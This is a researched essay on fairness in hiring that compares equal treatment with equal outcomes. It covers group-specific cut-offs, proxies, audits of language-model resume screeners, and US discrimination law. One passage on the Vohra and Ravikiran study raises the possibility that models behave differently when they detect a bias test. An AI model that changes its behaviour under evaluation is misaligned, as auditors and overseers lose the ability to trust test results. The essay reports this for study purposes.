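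Accuracy here means agreement with past decisions, so the fall from 96% to 74% is a real loss only if those decisions were good. The drop is large partly because hair length was the only feature besides experience. But the unfairness to short-haired women has a more general cause, which is that the constraint rewards whatever distinguishes women from men and so disadvantages women who have less of it.

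### Separate cut-offs

Lipton and colleagues argue that an employer who wants more equal rates should use sex openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. Let p(x, a) be the probability that an applicant with features x from group a is qualified. The accuracy of a hiring rule is then

accuracy = 2 × E[D × (p(X, A) − ½)] + a constant

Hiring someone raises accuracy if they are more likely than not to be qualified, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the employer has decided what share of each group to hire. The most accurate way to fill each share is to hire the group's members with the highest p, which means setting one cut-off per group. Any other rule with the same shares rejects someone while hiring a less promising member of the same group. Swapping those two people would improve accuracy without changing either group's selection rate.

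In the simulation, the employer would require less experience of women and more of men. Hair would not matter, and a more experienced woman would always rank above a less experienced one.

The argument has several conditions:

- The employer must know the true probabilities. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) points out that, in practice, whether using the attribute improves a model depends on how much training data there is and how complex the model is.
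- The goal must be accuracy, or another measure that gives each hire a fixed cost and each qualified hire a fixed benefit. This leaves out later effects, such as the changes in workers' incentives to train that Coate and Loury describe.
- The constraint must concern selection rates, such as a limit on the gap or ratio between them. Lipton and colleagues show that separate cut-offs are also best when the number of posts is fixed, or when nobody in the disadvantaged group may lose a post they would otherwise have got.
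- No block of applicants may be tied. Without this condition, separate cut-offs are still at least as accurate as any blind rule with the same selection rates, but there may be several equally good rules.

Others have extended the result. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the most accurate rules when there are several protected attributes. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) combine group-specific cut-offs with some randomness. On two standard datasets, their method approximately satisfied three conditions at once: parity of outcome, equalized odds, and equal success rates among those selected. Exact versions of these conditions usually conflict.

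### Guessing an applicant's group

The example of the Blue and Green employer can show how much an employer loses by equalising outcomes without looking at group membership. Suppose that 75% of Blues and 20% of Greens live in the north of the city, whether or not they have certificates, and everyone else lives in the south. Neighbourhood has no effect on job performance, and 80% of certified workers and 20% of uncertified workers succeed. The employer wants to fill 560 posts with 280 Blues and 280 Greens.

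It can expect 448 successes if it knows everyone's group. If it knows only who has a certificate, it can expect only 263, by using a lottery. If it knows certificates and neighbourhoods but not groups, it can expect at most 432, by using the rule in the table.

| Applicant | Chance of being Blue | Chance of success | Adjustment | Score | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, south | 38% | 80 | +9 | 89 | 100% |
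| Certified, north | 88% | 80 | −31 | 49 | 28% |
| Uncertified, south | 15% | 20 | +29 | 49 | 4% |
| Uncertified, north | 68% | 20 | −15 | 5 | 0% |

The adjustment depends only on how likely the applicant is to be Blue. The employer hires everyone who scores above 49 and some of those who score exactly 49, in the proportions that give each group 280 posts. A certified Green from the north has a 28% chance of a job, while a certified Blue from the south is certain to get one. If the employer had chosen at random among certificate holders, both would have had a 62% chance. The 60 certified Greens in the north are in much the same position as the short-haired women.

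The rule is blind, but it violates parity of treatment given the certificate because it hires 86% of certified Greens and 46% of certified Blues.

Divol and Gaucher (2024) show in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that such adjustments are typical when predicting a number, such as a salary, for people in two groups. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate blind prediction with the same distribution in both groups depends on the ordinary prediction and on an estimate of the person's group. They note that earlier work had proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions.

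They also prove that the best blind prediction can put people from the same group in the wrong order, which does not happen when the predictor is allowed to use group membership. The best blind hiring rules can also reject an applicant under a lenient standard but accept the same applicant under a stricter one.

Neighbourhood is irrelevant to the work, but adding it to the files raised the expected successes from 263 to 432. Lipton and colleagues warn that these methods give designers an incentive to add features that reveal people's group but don't predict how well they will do. If every Blue lived in the north and every Green in the south, the employer could hire 47% of certified northerners and 93% of certified southerners. Without looking at anyone's group, it would make the same decisions as an employer with separate standards for Blues and Greens.

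### What neural networks learn

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether real neural networks infer the hidden protected attribute. The researchers trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict a characteristic such as smiling, while penalising differences in prediction rates between groups defined by another characteristic, such as sex. They then tried to recover the second characteristic from the networks' internal representations of the photographs.

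They did this for 72 pairs of characteristics, with up to 12 strengths of penalty for each. In 71 pairs, the protected characteristic tended to become easier to recover as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks were predicting whether people had been labelled attractive, a strong penalty made it possible to recover people's sex with 98% accuracy, over eight percentage points higher than without a penalty.

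A person's sex may be recoverable from a network that does not use it, so Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that explicitly predicted sex and adjusted each person's score accordingly. Its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks on some tasks. The researchers could also identify people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted if they had appeared to be the other sex.

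The penalised networks were about as accurate as networks with separate cut-offs for the same gap in selection rates, although in the attractiveness task the penalty could not reduce the gap below about ten percentage points. Blindness probably reduced accuracy only slightly because a person's sex can usually be inferred from a photograph. It may be harder to infer from a CV, in which case blindness would probably lower accuracy more. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect their conclusions to apply to methods that remove information about group membership from the data, such as Edwards and Storkey's.

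### Leaving identity out of the training data

An employer could also remove group membership from the training data. The employer could then no longer steer the formula towards equal rates, but the formula could still treat the groups differently through proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that some proxies are also relevant to the decision, so removing them as well would discard relevant information.

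*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) describes how hiding identity from the training data can fail. Suppose the records show that 80% of certified Blues and 60% of certified Greens succeeded, wherever they lived. Certified northerners are mostly Blue, so 78% of them succeeded, compared with 68% of certified southerners. A model trained on these records without group labels learns to prefer northerners, although neighbourhood makes no difference within either group.

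Zhu's remedy is to train the model with group included, then give every applicant the average of two predictions, one as if they were Blue and one as if they were Green. If the two predictions have equal weight, every certified applicant scores 70%, wherever they live. A Blue and a Green with the same file get the same score, so the finished rule is blind to group. Zhu's method uses group during training to stop proxies from standing in for it, whereas the methods that Lipton and colleagues criticise use it to make proxies count in favour of one group.

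This requirement does not immediately equalise hiring, because fewer Greens have certificates. But Zhu proves that it would lead to equal hiring rates in a version of Coate and Loury's model, because equal standards give both groups the same incentive to train. Once workers have responded, the groups are equally qualified and employers hire them at the same rate, even if the regulator withdraws the requirement.

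A blind rule can therefore produce equal outcomes without favouring either group, provided unequal standards caused the gap. Zhu finds that the method still works fairly well with some kinds of biased data. But if poor schools made training harder for Greens, equal standards might still leave a gap.

### Opposite conclusions from the same result

In *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller (2021) argue that when outcomes differ between racial groups, using predictions to advance racial justice will often require deliberately taking race into account. They describe three possible policies. The law could continue to require blindness to protected characteristics, which they think allows models to compound existing disadvantage. It could let institutions use these characteristics to reduce inequality in a few specified areas. Or it could require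 institutions to consider how best to make outcomes more equal, and let them use protected characteristics to do so.

*A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) describes a social media site that shows people the job advertisements they are most likely to click on. Women click more often on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, so the site shows them more of these. In the example, the site's engineers find that the best way to narrow the gap between men and women is to include gender in the model. However, adding gender to a model that predicts clicks could widen the gap, because the model could then target women with low-paid jobs more precisely. The engineers would have to use gender specifically to offset the difference.

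Defenders of blindness can accept that equalising outcomes usually requires taking group into account, and conclude that employers should not try to equalise them. They believe a person's group is morally irrelevant to whether they should get a job. They would accept unequal hiring rates if an employer could equalise them only by preferring some applicants for their group, openly or through a proxy.

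The theorem about cut-offs cannot settle this, because it concerns only the most efficient way to reach a goal. The case for blindness is weak if examiners have wrongly failed skilled Greens, but much stronger if the certificate is accurate.

Both sides have reason to reject the hair-length rule. It distributes the benefits of a preference for women badly, and it hides that preference from people who would object to it. Both could accept it if an employer used data on race to discover that a diploma requirement excluded many Black workers and did not predict performance, then dropped the requirement for everyone. Its failure to predict performance would be a reason to drop it even if all racial groups had diplomas at the same rate, whereas the hair-length rule rewards long hair only because women are more likely to have it.

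### Preferences instead of parity

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, propose letting a decision-maker use different rules for different groups if no group would rather have another's. Let Bₐ(r) be the share of group a that would get a good outcome under rule r. Preferred treatment requires

Bₐ(rₐ) ≥ Bₐ(rₐ′) for every pair of groups a and a′

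where rₐ is the rule for group a. Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and this condition applies the idea to whole groups. A second condition, preferred impact, requires each group to do at least as well as it would under a given rule with equal selection rates.

In one simulation, Zafar and colleagues found that separate rules for each group, with no fairness constraint, were 87% accurate and gave good outcomes to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. A blind rule, which ignored group membership, was only 57% accurate when it had to give both groups good outcomes at the same rate. Preferred treatment was also 87% accurate, but the groups' rates were still 20% and 84%. Preferred impact was 76% accurate and gave both groups more good outcomes than the blind rule. On three real datasets, each condition alone reduced accuracy less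 than parity did, but requiring both was slightly less accurate than parity on one of them.

These conditions are most useful when good outcomes are not scarce, as with loans that a bank can profitably make to everyone who is likely to repay. They help much less when the number of jobs is fixed. If an employer has 560 posts for two groups of 1,000, it cannot hire more than 28% of one group without hiring less than 28% of the other, so preferred impact requires equal hiring rates. If it achieves these by hiring 93% of certified Greens and 47% of certified Blues, Blues would prefer the Greens' rule, which would give jobs to 56% of Blues instead of 28%. The employer could keep the rates equal and prevent this preference only by giving certified Greens no better chance than uncertified ones.

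Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a group can also be satisfied when many of its members are not. "Fairness without harm" has a similar limitation. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) defines it as making a model fairer without increasing its error for any group. A certified Blue could still lose a job under this condition, as long as the model's error for Blues as a whole did not increase.

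### Withholding information from human employers

People also guess what they cannot observe about an individual from the average for that person's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm that avoids hiring women because women leave the workforce more often on average, which penalises the women who would have stayed.

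Many US states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. The applications varied in the applicant's apparent race and whether he had a felony conviction. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Agan and Starr think the employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

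Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) looked at employment instead of callbacks, comparing places that adopted these laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. This evidence is less secure, because when Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws, they found a similar effect in the survey Doleac and Hansen used but no clear effect in a larger one.

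Hiding names can also hurt the candidates it is meant to help. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) studied a French programme in which the public employment service randomly sent firms either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Candidates from immigrant backgrounds or deprived neighbourhoods had about a one in ten chance of an interview with ordinary résumés and one in 22 with anonymous ones. Other candidates' chances rose from about one in eight to one in six. The firms had volunteered and seem to have been unusually open to minority candidates. When they could see names, they may have made allowances for weaknesses in those candidates' résumés, such as a gap in employment. The results are therefore weak evidence of what compulsory anonymity would do at firms that discriminate.

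An algorithm that loses access to criminal records may also rely more on correlated features, such as neighbourhood. But the effect may not be the same size as in Agan and Starr's experiment. Employers there seem to have exaggerated the difference between groups. A model trained on accurate records of performance would not do this, but one trained on those employers' past decisions could. The French result is a closer parallel, because a blind model cannot make allowances for an applicant's group either. The diabetes model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian patients for this reason.

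Algorithms are also easier to test. A developer can train one model with criminal records and another without, run both on the same applicants, and compare the results before using either to hire. But this does not show what happens when a manager who can see applicants' names makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) studies how including protected characteristics in a prediction affects disparities when the person using it has inaccurate beliefs. For example, a manager who overestimates how often Black applicants have criminal records might mark them down even if the score already takes records into account. To learn the effect of a blind algorithm, an employer therefore has to check both how it scores applicants and whom managers hire.

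## What audits of hiring systems find under each test

Researchers check hiring systems in two main ways. To test treatment, they submit applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex and see whether the system's answers change. To test outcomes, they count how many real applicants from each group the system selects.

The two methods can give conflicting results for the same employer. Under the certificate rule, applications that differ only in the applicant's group will show no difference in treatment, although the employer selects 34% of Blues and 22% of Greens. Under the equalised rule, the employer selects 28% of each group, but changing "Blue" to "Green" on a certified applicant's form raises the chance of a job from 40% to 70%.

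### Changing only the name

In a paired-résumé experiment, researchers apply for real jobs as invented people and signal each applicant's race or sex through the name. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,600 such applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

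The two applications in a pair were not identical, which an employer might have noticed. Instead, a computer drew each applicant's school, work history and other details at random, without regard to the name. Let x stand for everything on the application except the name. Since x has the same distribution for both sets of names,

P(D = 1 | white name) − P(D = 1 | Black name) = Σₓ [P(D = 1 | white name, x) − P(D = 1 | Black name, x)] × P(x)

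The left side compares overall selection rates, as parity of outcome does. The right side is the average difference in treatment between applicants whose files are otherwise the same. The two sides are equal because the researchers gave both groups the same credentials, which is seldom the case in real applicant pools.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap remained 2.1 percentage points after Kline and colleagues adjusted for other details. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method expected to include about one company wrongly.

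Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A company's gender gap typically differed from the average by 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the overall racial gap. Opposite preferences that cancel out in the average are evidently common across a labour market, though they may be rare within one employer.

Kline and colleagues note that the experiment can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with qualifications outside the range they used. Some employers required personality tests, and the researchers made sure that every invented applicant passed. If real Black applicants fail such tests more often than white applicants, the experiment cannot detect the difference.

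### The same experiment on language models

Many employers now use software to screen applications, and some of it relies on large language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the experiment on 14 of these models, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in each pair were identical apart from the name, which was possible because a model judges each request separately. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should advance to a phone screen.

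The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and † marks those small enough to be due to chance. A positive number means the gap is in favour of white applicants or men. The second and last columns are from the race test.

| Model | Applicants advanced | White minus Black | Men minus women | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† | 7.4% |
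| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† | 8.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
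| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names and men, but none of the 13 later models did. Nine of them favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast would not pass a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

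Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. The evidence that later models do not favour white names is strong because it covers eight developers, but the evidence about the earlier generation comes from a single model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the work developers do after initial training to make models behave well first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to zero. This would explain why models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, but the study did not test how training affects the gaps.

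They also say that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more biased than human employers, for whom they give a gap of 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate for employers is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's gap. Equal gaps also have different relative effects when selection rates differ this much. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so a Black name reduced the chance of contact by about 8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so a Black name reduced the chance of advancing by only 2%, but raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

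The last column of the table shows that a small average gap can conceal many differing answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the racial gap was close to zero, yet almost 12% of the pairs received different answers. The White applicant got the better answer in 1,382 pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. Gemma 4 had a larger racial gap but gave different answers to only 2.3% of pairs. gpt-oss-120b did better on parity of treatment, because group made little difference on average, but Gemma 4 did better on the stricter standard of individual fairness, because it more often gave the same answer to two people with the same qualifications. Some of the differing answers may be due to random variation in how the software runs rather than to the names.

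### Do newer models still respond to names?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ask whether such findings reflect the models or the tests. They sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

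In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes an average gap of one point in either direction. Gao and colleagues found a one-point gap for Qwen3.5 397B, the only model in both studies, and that model could still have such a gap if the other four do not. When the models rated applicants, they scored those with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names. This difference is too small to remain statistically significant after the correction, but it is in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' results. Both studies are consistent with a small preference for Black names in some recent models, and neither suggests that these models have the bias that Kline and colleagues found among employers.

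A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names of different races, the models always returned a tie. When asked the purpose of the request afterwards, they usually described it as a test for bias. But they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. The researchers therefore based their conclusions about ranking on sets of candidates with varied qualifications, which the models described as a bias test only 2% of the time.

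The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Those listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, roughly twice the largest effect of any group of names, although the difference between the two effects was uncertain. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) instead found an advantage for candidates listed last. When the weaker of two résumés came second, two of the study's four models chose it more often than the stronger one. Listing applicants alphabetically could turn an order effect into a group effect, because some initials are more common in some groups, and an audit that shuffles the order would miss this.

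Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames, comparing those associated with the officially disadvantaged Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with others. They found no overall effect on scores or shortlisting. But when they removed two required qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, one model gave it 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some showed the opposite pattern, so they are not evidence of caste bias. They do show that a résumé's score can differ greatly between two surnames even when the average effect is near zero.

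Vohra and Ravikiran's data also show how easily a comparison can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring test, the models seemed to disfavor Black applicants. They then found that the Black names in that subset were attached to weaker applications. When they compared different names on the same applications, the effect disappeared.

### Does the better candidate win?

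A screener that ignores qualifications can easily pass a name test, just as a lottery satisfies parity of treatment. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score for it fell from 72 to 60. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted every version. It was not distinguishing between applicants, so its yes-or-no answers would have been the same whatever their names.

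Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested for both faults. They started from real job advertisements and generated a résumé with every required qualification. To make unequal pairs, they removed up to three of those qualifications or added up to three that the employer preferred. The better candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so the ranking did not depend on how the qualifications were weighted. To make equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race or sex. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

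These are some of the results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Gemma 3 usually picked the better candidate, but it also picked one most of the time when the two were equal. Llama 3.3 almost never chose between equal candidates, but it often declined to choose even when one was better. A test with only equal pairs would have ranked Llama 3.3 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at recognising the stronger candidate.

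Models had more trouble choosing the better candidate when the two differed by a single qualification. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of those pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Most models' mistakes were failures to choose, which a human reviewer could correct. With real résumés from an online forum, models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average, so the figures in the table probably overstate the models' accuracy.

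Employers usually have to choose someone, so Castleman and colleagues also made the models pick one of two equally qualified candidates. Parity then requires each group to be picked about half the time. White men were picked least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the preference against white men was weaker or reversed. The models may have used names to guess who spoke German, even though the candidates listed the same qualifications, which should have made guessing unnecessary. This would be statistical discrimination, which human employers also practise.

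Gao and colleagues found that the remaining bias ran in the same direction. Both studies mainly used models that their developers have since replaced.

### Selection rates in a real applicant pool

Audits that use invented applicants cannot show how a system affects real ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for many employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

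Applicants to these positions played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The company then recommended applicants who scored above a cut-off. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications.

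Across all positions, the models recommended 58% of applications from white people, 57% from Hispanic people, 53% from Asian people and 53% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest. US regulators usually treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of "adverse impact" if the difference is statistically significant, so the pooled figures would not prompt an investigation.

The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. About 11% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward, roughly a quarter of those the two groups sent to these positions.

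The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes them as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 31% applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group, as did 19% of Asian applicants. None of these percentages is the share of applicants whom the software wrongly rejected, which can't be determined from the records.

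### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens 100 Blues and 100 Greens for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for finance jobs. It recommends 60 Greens and 40 Blues for the warehouse jobs, and 60 Blues and 40 Greens for the finance jobs. Each group has an overall selection rate of 50%, but for each job type one group's rate is two thirds of the other's. The higher rate for Greens in warehouse jobs does not help a Green who wants to work in finance.

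Grouping pymetrics positions by occupation was enough to hide nearly all the adverse impact. Pooling had the opposite effect at Berkeley, where the university's overall figures showed a large gap that was mostly absent within departments. In both cases, separating the totals means adding the position or department to the permitted variables. This is easier to justify for pymetrics because its clients are separate employers, each responsible for its own hiring.

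Breaking results into smaller categories can also reveal gaps within one institution. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and send shortlists to employers. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's, and women aged 46 to 55 were at a similar disadvantage.

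People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. They had no selection rate, so an audit of selection rates alone would not have revealed their absence. Galdón-Clavell found the omission by comparing the pool with the city's labour force.

### What these records show about equal treatment

Neither set of records measures how qualified the applicants were. The Barcelona records are compatible with three explanations for why women were less likely to reach a shortlist: staff favoured men, the database's search function favoured men, or the male and female candidates had different experience.

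Pymetrics' models scored applicants only on how they played the games, so two applicants who played identically got the same score from the same model, whatever their race. The system therefore satisfies parity of treatment if game results are the permitted variables, but it fails parity of outcome in many positions.

It matters more whether the games measure something the jobs need. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell, because they had no independent evidence of who would have worked well. If the games predict performance equally well for every group, the gaps reflect differences that a defender of parity of treatment would allow. If they do not, the employers rejected good applicants, disproportionately Black and Asian ones, for irrelevant reasons.

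The company also tried to prevent adverse impact when it built its models, and outside researchers had confirmed this for seven of them, but the gaps still appeared. A model can have equal selection rates among the people its developers test it on and unequal rates among later applicants, so employers who rely on such methods need to keep checking the rates.

Missing data make all these figures less certain. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded positions with too few who did. They think this led them to underestimate total adverse impact. Applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who did not.

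A vendor could treat every group alike and select them all at the same rate, yet still shut the same individuals out of many jobs. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them for every application made through it in that time, so someone rejected by one model was more likely to be rejected by the next. In the same records, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, where employers used their own methods, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce.

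### Separating job-relevant differences from proxies

Comparing selection rates combines the effects of qualifications, names and addresses, while changing only the name on a résumé leaves out most of these effects. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure each effect in *PopResume*, using US population surveys to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations. In these résumés, race, sex, education, experience, names and home states are correlated roughly as they are among American workers, whereas a paired experiment deliberately breaks those links.

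Language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then used path-specific methods to divide each gap between groups into three parts. The first runs through education and years of experience, which they count as job-relevant. The second runs through names and addresses, which they count as proxies. The remainder is a direct effect of race or sex.

They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute.

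- In 53 combinations, job-relevant differences and proxies both contributed to the gap.
- In six, only job-relevant differences did.
- In another six, only proxies did.
- In six, there was almost no overall gap because a direct effect in favour of one group cancelled out an indirect effect in favour of the other.

An audit of average scores would have found nothing wrong in the last six.

The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, although those résumés didn't state the applicant's race or sex. A model would have to infer these from something else in the résumé, most likely the name, so the boundary between a direct effect and a proxy effect depends partly on how the researchers coded names and other details. Adding a photograph made the direct effect noticeably larger in eight of 20 comparisons, which is easier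 to explain.

Yu and colleagues count education as job-relevant in every occupation, so their method would have classed the effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement as legitimate, though they acknowledge that other classifications are possible. They have not yet tested the method on models with a known amount of bias, which would show whether its results are accurate.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) checks each decision for unfairness by rescoring the person with the race, sex and age group that the system favours, and flags the decision if it changes. On census records in which a high income stood in for a job offer, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not bring the lower rate up to 80% of the higher. The remaining gap came from differences between groups in education, working hours and type of employer,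 so equal treatment left outcomes unequal, as it did under the certificate rule.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it tests | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names on applications to employers (Kline and colleagues) | Parity of treatment, on average | The rest of the application, through random assignment | Later stages of hiring, and the effects of tests and credentials on real applicants |
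| Different names in requests to models (Gao and colleagues; Vohra and Ravikiran; Roy and colleagues) | Parity of treatment in the model's answers | The rest of the résumé | What recruiters do with the answers, and whether the model recognises good candidates |
| Equal and unequal pairs (Castleman and colleagues) | Parity of treatment, and whether the better candidate wins | The list of relevant qualifications | Strengths that a list does not capture, and who applies in practice |
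| Selection rates by position (Bommasani and colleagues) | Parity of outcome within each position | The position | Whether the applicants were equally qualified, and who never applied |
| Selection rates by salary and age (Galdón-Clavell) | Parity of outcome within each category | Salary band or age group | The applicants' qualifications, and which stage caused a gap |
| Gaps divided by pathway (Yu and colleagues) | How much of a gap comes through job-relevant differences | One set of variables at a time | Qualifications other than education and experience, and real applicants |

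An employer can learn more by combining these designs than by relying on one. If changing the name has no effect but selection rates among real applicants differ, the difference comes from who applied or from another criterion the system uses. The employer can then check whether that criterion predicts performance equally well in each group. If changing the name has an effect but selection rates are equal, the system may be favouring one group enough to offset a difference in credentials. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the credentials were accurate, which neither test can establish.

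## How discrimination law treats the two notions

An audit may find that an employer ignores applicants' names but selects groups at different rates. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on why it uses its criteria and how well they serve the job. The main US statute on employment discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability.

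Applicants can bring two kinds of claim under Title VII. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant alleges that an employer treated them worse because of a protected attribute. In a disparate impact claim, the applicant alleges that a neutral practice excludes more of one group than another without sufficient justification.

### Disparate treatment

An employer that follows the equalised rule is openly committing disparate treatment, because it prefers certified Greens to certified Blues. Good intentions are not a general defence. It also does not matter whether Blues are the majority, because the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that claimants from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard than anyone else.

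The prohibition on disparate treatment resembles parity of treatment, but it concerns an employer's reasons. Suppose an employer hires only people who live in the west of the city, where few Greens live. It committed disparate treatment if it chose the west to keep Greens out, even though its rule is blind to group membership, but not if it chose the west because people who live there arrive on time. Certified Greens have the same low chance of a job in both cases, so frequencies alone cannot establish the employer's reason.

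Few employers admit to a discriminatory reason, so claimants usually need indirect evidence. Under a method the Supreme Court set out in 1973, a rejected applicant can begin by showing that they were qualified and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer then has to give a lawful reason, which the applicant can try to show is a pretext. In 1977 the Court also accepted hiring figures, together with individuals' accounts of their experiences, as evidence of a pattern of intentional discrimination. In such a case, a gap in selection rates matters as evidence of the employer's reasons.

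### Disparate impact

The Supreme Court created disparate impact liability in *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's requirements that workers have a diploma and pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that lack of intent did not excuse the requirements. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

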